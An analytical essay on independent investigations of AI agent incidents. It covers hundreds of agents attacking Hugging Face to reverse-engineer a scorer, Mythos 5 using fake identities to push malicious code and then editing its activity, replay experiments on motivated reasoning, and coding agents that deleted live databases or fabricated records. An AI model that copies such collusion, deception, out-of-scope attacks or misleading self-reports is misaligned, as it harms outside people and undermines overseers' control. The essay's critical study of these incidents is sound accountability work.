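Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the problems that followed could arise with any model that reads logs. One analysis agent left out much of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. But Wijk and colleagues found that Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The attacking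 agent had obtained approval from other agents on the message store, and when the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it cited that approval in suggesting that the first might have exaggerated.

The researchers also considered whether Sol might have lied to them. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have caught one. During the incident, the model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the researchers worried that reading about that cooperation might encourage more of it.

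These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The counts of messages and of agents that used the store came largely from text searches that a person could repeat. But the figure of about 700 attackers depended on Sol's classification of what each agent was doing, as did the finding that agents wrote very little about evading detection by people. A sympathetic reader might produce that kind of finding by mistake. The researchers cautioned that their searches could have missed stronger examples. OpenAI's own monitoring, still under way at the time, had also found nothing notable.

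Sol also found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Sympathy is a less likely explanation for this result, because an analyst inclined to excuse the agents would have been more likely to overcount such cases than to miss them.

Mythos 5's reasoning had misled Anthropic's monitor in a similar way. One way to test for this bias would be to give the same transcripts to another developer's model and compare the results. OpenAI might refuse to send raw chains of thought to a competitor, but it could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. That model could still misread the transcripts, but it would not be judging copies of itself.

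### Free computing, redactions and goodwill

METR takes no payment from companies for such assessments. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. The researchers used this access to analyse the incident, so it was not income in the ordinary sense, but they could not have done the work at this scale without it. The same was true of two other concessions. OpenAI raised their processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and gave them a version of Sol without the security filters that had been interrupting their work.

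The right to redact gave OpenAI more direct influence. It had agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so many of the others appear only as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details about how the main model was trained and used.

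The researchers told readers about the cuts, which was much better than deleting material silently. They marked the paraphrases, negotiated wording to describe many of the cuts, and stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Still, readers cannot judge whether the missing details about training would have changed their view of the cause. Paraphrasing also makes it harder to tell what an agent intended, since a slight change of wording can make a reckless agent sound confused.

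OpenAI also commented on successive drafts. In response, the researchers corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

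Investigators rarely disclose this, and the disclosure identifies a conflict of interest that a ban on fees does not remove, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies for its access. Even if every statement in the 91-page report is true, the pressure could have changed the order of the statements or softened their emphasis or tone, which strongly affect what journalists and legislators take from it. Readers do not know which decisions the pressure affected. Because of this conflict, the researchers' description of the exercise as "an excellent precedent" deserves less weight than their findings about the agents.

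### Was the investigation independent?

Critics objected to the terms. Common Dreams quotes two of them, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal investigator with the power to demand evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argues that trade secrets don't justify limited access, because the nuclear and aircraft industries also have intellectual property to protect and outsiders still get access to their systems.

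In its announcement, OpenAI described the work as an "independent investigation". The researchers reached their own conclusions, but they did not control the questions, the evidence or what they could publish. Under these terms, a company can gain much of the reputational benefit of outside scrutiny while keeping its most sensitive decisions out of scope.

The best argument for the arrangement is that it gave the public a much more detailed account of how the agents reasoned. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report was almost all text, with no code and none of the agents' messages. It also omitted the agents' prompt. The outside researchers did not reproduce the full prompt either, but they established that in it OpenAI told the agents to use only one intended method of attack and warned that they would fail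 if they used another. They also quoted agents acknowledging that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

The review also found that about 700 agents were responsible for the attack, when people had previously believed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already generate the test answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as legitimately found. Many news accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

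This difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them. OpenAI still called the search for solutions online a "primary driver", although it also wrote that many agents continued the attack after obtaining the correct answer. The evidence for the outsiders' emphasis is suggestive but not conclusive. They used Sol to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. The two motives were often hard to separate, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully.

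These results show that limited access was much better than none, but not that the limits were necessary. The critics' case is strongest on the topics that OpenAI excluded, especially training and safeguards, because a persuasive account of what the agents did cannot make up for failing to investigate why they behaved that way. It is weaker on the size of the attack and the agents' cooperation, where OpenAI supplied evidence that made the incident look worse. OpenAI had by then accepted responsibility in public, which may have made those facts easier to share. A company that still hoped to deny its part in an incident would have less reason to invite outside investigators.

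### Longer access and heavier redactions at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. That is roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 on OpenAI's premises. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR again took no fee but accepted free use of the company's models.

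METR's later work at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR published two documents about it on November 5. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and September, so Anthropic's September report remains the main account of why its models acted as they did.

The November documents show that a company's right to redact can keep evidence from readers even when an investigator has more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions,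 to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

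METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic allowed this disagreement to appear, even though it redacted much of the evidence in the accompanying assessment.

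A right to remove only confidential information could also hamper an incident investigation, because details of how a company trains its models are both valuable to competitors and essential to finding the root cause of a model's behaviour. OpenAI cut some of these details from a report that did not cover training. In an investigation that did, the explanation of the root cause could be the most heavily redacted part. Anthropic has already disclosed how it chose between two versions of Mythos 5, so METR should at least be able to discuss that decision.

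### The employees who talk to investigators

Both investigations relied on employees as well as documents. At OpenAI, the investigators needed staff to explain how the company had built its datasets, and they praised the researchers they spoke to for being forthcoming. Six weeks after the investigators' report came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which raised the question of how freely its employees could talk to METR.

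On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

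Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how to share it. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to see the policies and the messages, and know whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way. OpenAI's own investigation cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI is a party to it.

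The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the company's account is accurate. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute about contact with METR may answer the next investigator's questions more cautiously or not at all. Written terms that specify what staff may tell an investigator, and protect them for doing so, would reduce that risk.

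## The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic examine the same incident

When outsiders investigated at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company under investigation held all the records. In July 2026, an incident occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced models can do. This time, AISI held the transcripts. It had also designed the test, while Anthropic had trained the model behind nearly all of the bad behaviour, so each would benefit from a finding that blamed the other's work.

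The first public account was AISI's *Incident Report* of August 4. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times, with seven models on two simulated networks. Like the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, the challenge required the agents to find a hidden flag. But AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

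In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change, and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says some of the actions had limited effects.

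One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this unaided.

### The model, the test and the supervision

On October 23 both organisations published studies of why the model had behaved this way. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarises AISI's study, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe the experiments in full. Anthropic examined the main transcript in depth and also covered the other eight. The table includes Anthropic's earlier statements because its emphasis changed.

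| | AISI, August | Järviniemi and colleagues, October | Anthropic, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Persistent pursuit of the task, which led to deception that nobody had asked for | Biased reasoning, and a gap between what the model says when asked and what it does | Severe dishonesty |
| The test design | Open internet access, errors in some prompts, no instruction to leave outsiders alone | Outside the study's scope | Internet access that AISI had granted deliberately |
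| The supervision | Filters off, no monitoring built for the test, an outdated judgement of the risk | Mostly outside its scope, but biased reasoning may mislead monitors | Filters off |

AISI admits in its August column that an error in the prompt led the agent, in a number of runs, to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, though it adds that agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. It also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The behaviour began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

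Elsewhere, the same report describes the episode more favourably to AISI, as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and says it surfaced in "a controlled evaluation". But the test was not controlled in the way that mattered most to the maintainer, who had no part in it and had to stop the code personally.

Anthropic at first emphasised the test. In an August statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents. On August 31 Anthropic contrasted the incident with its own accidental exposures, pointing out that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. By October it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*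 (2026).

### Telling the model that its target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so one possible explanation for the attack was that the model had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. AISI tested this explanation by replaying the run with better information.

The replay used compaction, a feature of long agent runs. When a transcript grows too long for the model to process, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would have consequences for real people.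 The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a second model without internet access imitated the responses of GitHub and the other systems.

| What the researchers added to the neutral summary | Runs in which Mythos 5 continued the attack |
|---|---|
| All 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| All 16, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | 3 of 25 |

Adding more clarifications made no measurable difference to the rate of attack. "Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting or completing one.

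The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It could reach the right conclusion when asked, but it did not act on it when it resumed the task. An honest belief that the maintainer was fictional does not explain this behavior.

The experiment is less conclusive about what would have happened if a person had told Mythos 5 the truth. The clarifications appeared in notes that the model would take for its own, not in a message from someone else. The edited notes also contradicted themselves: even with all 16 clarifications, they listed the malicious code change among the next steps, alongside a remark that it would not lead to the flag. The result is good evidence that facts alone did not make Mythos 5 abandon a plan already under way,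 but a user who gave it the same facts at the start might have had more success.

AISI finds it concerning that the explicit prohibition failed in three runs. But the prohibition prevented the attack in the other 22, which supports faulting the test, because AISI had originally given the agents no such instruction. AISI explained in August that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The experiment cannot show how well a prohibition would have worked without the 16 clarifications, or in the original prompt. Still, the result fits Anthropic's September finding that a last-minute reminder of the rules usually stopped Mythos 5.

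Several other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

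### The reasons Mythos 5 gave

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 defended the claim that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that an AI ran the project, although many human programmers use that assistant. In 21%, it pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme.

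All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, as would be expected if the model was looking for a justification to continue. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often, even though its new observations were mostly evidence against this. A separate model judged that these observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and supported a link in one run.

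AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", which is close to the biased reasoning that Anthropic described in September. So two organisations with opposite stakes reached much the same diagnosis of the model from different incidents.

AISI and Anthropic's agreement on the July incident is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. AISI describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two teams worked closely together and discussed their findings before publication. AISI also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run the simulations and classify the results, including Opus 5's own. If Opus 5 tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, as GPT-5.6 Sol had at OpenAI, its classifications of Mythos 5 would more likely be too lenient than too harsh, so this tendency probably doesn't explain the findings against Mythos 5. It could, however, have distorted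 comparisons between developers or made Opus 5 look better than it should.

### Why newer models attacked less

AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. In each one, the model started from a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether it then attacked somebody outside the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the older Opus 4.8. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

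XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this improvement comes from better training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic has newer models to sell, so it benefits if the explanation is better training. AISI benefits from uncertainty because it is a reason to keep testing.

In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. A model that recognises such a test may behave well only during the test. AISI therefore says that it cannot confidently credit alignment training, but it does not say that the training did not help.

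Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 scenarios, but they often continued one in the replay, where the researchers placed them in the middle of it. The two measures differ because the replay also counted preparation. Even so, a developer that reported only the scenario results would make these models look safer than the replay suggests.

AISI's criticism extended to OpenAI. In September it had used the same kind of simulation to test GPT-6 Astra before release, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attack activity than in earlier OpenAI models. In the October study, Astra's rate of attempted delivery was 32%. That figure is hard to interpret because the model's output in 89% of runs correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated.

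### How far the findings followed each side's interest

In August each organisation's emphasis roughly matched its interests. AISI's admissions about its own test were an important exception. In October Anthropic strongly condemned its own model and wrote that the nine runs had "impacted real people and organizations". AISI, less bluntly, repeated that it had found no evidence of harm. Both descriptions can be true, since an attempt to deceive someone affects them even if it fails. But AISI had run the test, so the absence of harm matters more to its reputation than to Anthropic's.

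The narrower scope of the October study also helped AISI. Järviniemi and colleagues examined only how the model's alignment had contributed to the incident, and left the security of the tests to separate work at AISI. That division of labour is reasonable, and AISI had already admitted its mistakes, but in this study AISI ran detailed experiments on Anthropic's possible failings and none on its own. For example, the researchers varied what the model knew about its target but did not compare a correct prompt with a faulty one, so nobody can tell from their results how many of the attacks a correct prompt would have prevented.

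AISI had a reason to be gentle with Anthropic as well, because it needs developers' cooperation to test their models without filters and read their full chains of thought. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released a model without first giving it to AISI, which had never happened before. AISI had access to Mythos 5.1 by the time of its October study. Nothing in that study looks softened to keep Anthropic's goodwill, but a government investigator that depends on developers for access is less independent than its official status suggests.

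### Open questions and outside access

In August AISI could not say when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world. The October experiments make an honest mistake a less plausible explanation, but they rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which AISI has no clear way to verify.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its tasks. AISI could not test this because it had neither detailed information about the training nor the experimental data it needed. Anthropic has that information, but its search for a single root cause failed in September.

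Only a few researchers at the two organisations could read the unredacted transcripts. A larger group had versions with sensitive information removed. AISI published the edited summary and the list of invalid arguments, so readers can criticise the replay but can't check it against the original run.

AISI said in August that it intended to ask METR for an independent review. When the two studies appeared in October, AISI was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR, whose review was still to come. At that point, everyone who had published an analysis based on the full transcripts worked for the organisation that ran the test or the one that trained the model.

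## When the company using an agent and the company selling it disagree about the cause

Two widely reported commercial incidents got much less scrutiny than the one in AISI's test. In the first, a small software company lost its database and blamed its suppliers. In the second, Amazon was both the user and the seller of the agent, and disagreed with some of its own employees about the cause. An insurer deciding whether to cover such a loss would also have to decide what caused it.

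### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job in its staging environment, where programmers test changes. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live database, which PocketOS hosted with Railway.

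The company's founder, Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. The agent used it to make a single request that deleted the volume and, as far as Crane could tell, the backups. His latest usable copy was three months old, so the next morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

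Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. Abdelwahab responded on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Factor | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Railway gave no warning that the token could delete data | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up made the broadest one the easiest to choose |
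| Missing confirmation | One request could delete a live database | The request worked as it would for any script; the dashboard had a 48-hour delay, which now applies to such requests too |
| Backups | Railway stored them in the volume they were backing up | Railway also keeps off-site copies, and recovered the data |
| Instructions | The agent broke Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own | Nobody told the agent to delete a database |
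| Model behaviour | The agent chose deletion "entirely on its own initiative" | The agent's interpretation of its task drifted |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that every token is "effectively root", meaning it gives complete control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. He describes how much of an account these tokens cover, but not which operations they allow. A token for the staging environment alone would presumably have protected the live database. It's less clear whether PocketOS could have had one limited to managing domains.

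Crane's list of failures leaves out his own company's. PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane blames Railway's design for the token problem, and Abdelwahab largely concedes this. Crane has a weaker answer for the missing copy, because he quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

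Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have published an account of the cause. Crane quotes Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails", but does not say whether PocketOS required a person to approve the agent's commands. Cursor's logs should show whether it did. Railway should have the record of the request and the token's permissions, and PocketOS has the conversation and its project rules. Anthropic could run the model again if it had the transcript, but Crane published only the deletion command and the agent's later explanation.

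*9 seconds*, by the newsletter writer mhsu2112, tries to go further with a prototype accident report, which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 helped to produce from public sources. The report emphasises conditions that existed before the agent acted, namely the powerful token, the instant deletion and the lack of an independent backup. A person or an ordinary script with the same token could have sent the same request, but a person would be much less likely to delete a storage volume to fix a credential mismatch, so the agent's choice was also a cause. The report has its own conflict of interest, since one of the models that helped to write it is a later version of the one that deleted the database.

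### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. The agent answered that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Such statements are becoming familiar. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologised.

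A person who confesses may remember making the decision, but a language model answers by continuing the text of the session, and a different model given the same text might well write a similar confession. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs and may give misleading explanations because these please the user. For example, an angry customer who asks why the agent deleted his database encourages it to apologize. In experiments described in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a change of framing altered what models reported about their own state, even though their functional state stayed the same.

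The PocketOS confession shows how hindsight can enter an agent's account. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, the software programmers use to track versions of their code, but deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. The agent wrote afterwards that the deletion was "far worse". That is a fair reading of the rule's purpose, but the confession doesn't show that the agent read the rule that way, or considered it at all, before it acted. Crane had asked the agent about its own conduct, and the confession, as he quotes it, never mentions the token or the backups.

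A model's insightful explanation of its mistake may also be weak evidence that it was judging well at the time. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and sexes of their writers, then revealed the truth and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. It also had the lowest accuracy of the six in the basic version of the task (23%, when guessing would give 33%) and the highest average confidence (88%). Its diagnosis may have been correct, since it kept assigning a teenager's formal answer to adults, but the diagnosis was no sign of good judgement elsewhere. The study used only three texts, so it cannot show how common this is.

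Other evidence is more favorable to models' explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers gave models' explanations to other models and asked them to predict what the models that wrote them would do. The explanations helped in every case, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But some were badly misleading. In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and cited a principle against taking active measures, then swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

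A confession is therefore a useful source of hypotheses. The most important claim in this one is that the agent believed it was deleting staging data, which would make the deletion a mistake rather than misalignment. An investigator with the transcript could test this by rerunning the agent from just before the deletion, with an added note that the volume also held live data. If the agent still deleted the volume, that belief was not the main reason. What the model wrote before the deletion would also be better evidence than what it wrote afterwards, despite the weaknesses of chain of thought as evidence.

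AI Investigations, an open collection of case files and guidance, treats an agent's statements about itself as "artifacts, not testimony". It advises incident responders not to ask the agent for its reasons in the first hours. Its file on the coding company Replit describes how an agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite a freeze on changes, fabricated records, and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Anyone who believed that claim would have given up on data they could still restore.

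### Amazon's outage and the Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

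Amazon replied in a post that GeekWire identifies as "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon stressed that the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

| Factor | Amazon | The Financial Times' sources |
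|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The engineer's role was broader than expected | AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them |
| Missing confirmation | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | The engineers did not require a second person's approval, as they normally would |
| Backups | Not raised | Not raised |
| Instructions | Users configure which actions Kiro can take | Engineers let the agent solve the problem without intervening |
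| Model behaviour | It was a "coincidence" that AI was involved | Kiro chose to delete the environment |

Amazon was both the deployer and the vendor of Kiro, and it blamed the engineer rather than the tool. As the vendor, it had a reason to do so, because it sells Kiro to other companies and an isolated staff error does the product less damage than a fault in the tool would.

Amazon's finding could still be correct, but the published reasons don't establish it. A broad role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did, or why the default request for authorisation failed to prevent it. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack about that default but didn't explain what happened to it in December. If the engineer approved a clear request to delete the environment, the engineer made an error. If the request was vague, the fault lies partly in Kiro's design. If somebody had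 switched the requests off, the fault depends on who did so and whether Amazon allowed it.

Amazon also argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. This argument has the same weakness as the point about the PocketOS token. It shows that the permissions were dangerous, but not that an engineer working by hand would have deleted the environment. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so at least part of the "user error" was a gap in the company's own procedures.

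The two sides disagree about how many incidents there were. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the second event was only internal, but someone who read only the denial would probably conclude that there was no second event. Amazon wrote an internal report on the December outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

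### The pull towards blaming people

Amazon's choice of words fits a pattern that Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found in older accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading information and the plant's managers had ignored trouble with the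 pipes for weeks. Elish also examines the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which heavy automation had shaped what the pilots could see and do. She chose her cases to show how the misattribution happens, so they cannot show how often it does.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale. When only one driver had made an error, they blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both had failed to act, they blamed the human more.

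*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports the average blame scores from the first study, which had 786 participants. When a machine drove and a human was the backup, the human scored about 73 and the machine 57. When the roles were reversed, the human scored 78 and the machine 53. A machine that shared the car with another machine scored about 68 for the same failure, so the presence of a human reduced the blame on the machine.

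The effect was about 17 points in the first study but less than 3 in the last, which used imitation newspaper articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but a gap of 3 points would rarely decide who gets the blame.

People sometimes see the AI as more of a cause than its user. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal contribution at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had specifically ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Mentioning the developer reduced the responsibility that participants assigned to the user but not to the AI.

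These results suggest that how a company describes an incident will influence who gets the blame. Crane described an innocent task and an agent that chose a destructive method, which resembles the case in which people mostly blame the AI. Amazon described an engineer's faulty permissions and left out the agent's choice. But the participants were all lay people who received the facts, whereas an investigator has to establish them and can check what a company's account leaves out.

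### When user error is the right finding

Sometimes the user is at fault. Someone who orders an agent to delete a database, or approves an action without reading a clear warning, has caused a loss that a better model might not have prevented. A rule against blaming users would favor customers, just as a finding of "user error" favors vendors.

To support the finding, an investigator needs to show that the user had real control and enough information to use it. The settings history should show who granted the permissions or disabled the approvals, and when. The approval log should show the exact words on the screen, so the investigator can check whether they named the live system and warned that the deletion was permanent. The vendor's documentation should match what the product did. For Kiro, Amazon should have all of these records.

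Reruns can then separate the user's contribution from the agent's. The investigator would restore the environment in a sandbox, give the agent the same broad permissions and the same task, and count how often it deletes something. If it almost always finds a safer solution or asks first, and deletes only after the user's particular instruction, the case for user error is strong. If it often deletes without such an instruction, the permissions merely allowed a fault in the agent to do damage. Narrowing the permissions would prevent the deletion in either case, so the success of that fix does not prove that the user was the main cause.

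PocketOS, the user, made an error in not keeping a recent outside backup, whatever caused the deletion, because a hardware fault or a hostile employee could also have left it without its data. The missing backup explains why the firm was without its data that weekend but not why the agent deleted the volume, so an honest report would give the two findings separately.

### Incidents with only the operator's account

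For some incidents, only one party has given an account of the cause. On February 22, 2026, an agent built on the software OpenClaw bulk-deleted emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta. It had instructions not to act, and it ignored commands to stop. The usual explanation is that the agent's summary of its transcript, written during compaction, left out the instruction. AI Investigations notes that this explanation is the operator's reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it. It is plausible, and if the summary survives, an investigator could easily check whether it contains the instruction. Even if the instruction is missing, the investigator would still have to explain why the agent ignored the later commands.

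In another case from that month, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library Matplotlib after the project rejected its code. Nobody has reliably identified who was running the agent, so nobody can question its operator or confirm that it acted alone. As of its last review in June 2026, AI Investigations had found no published formal investigation of any incident in its files.

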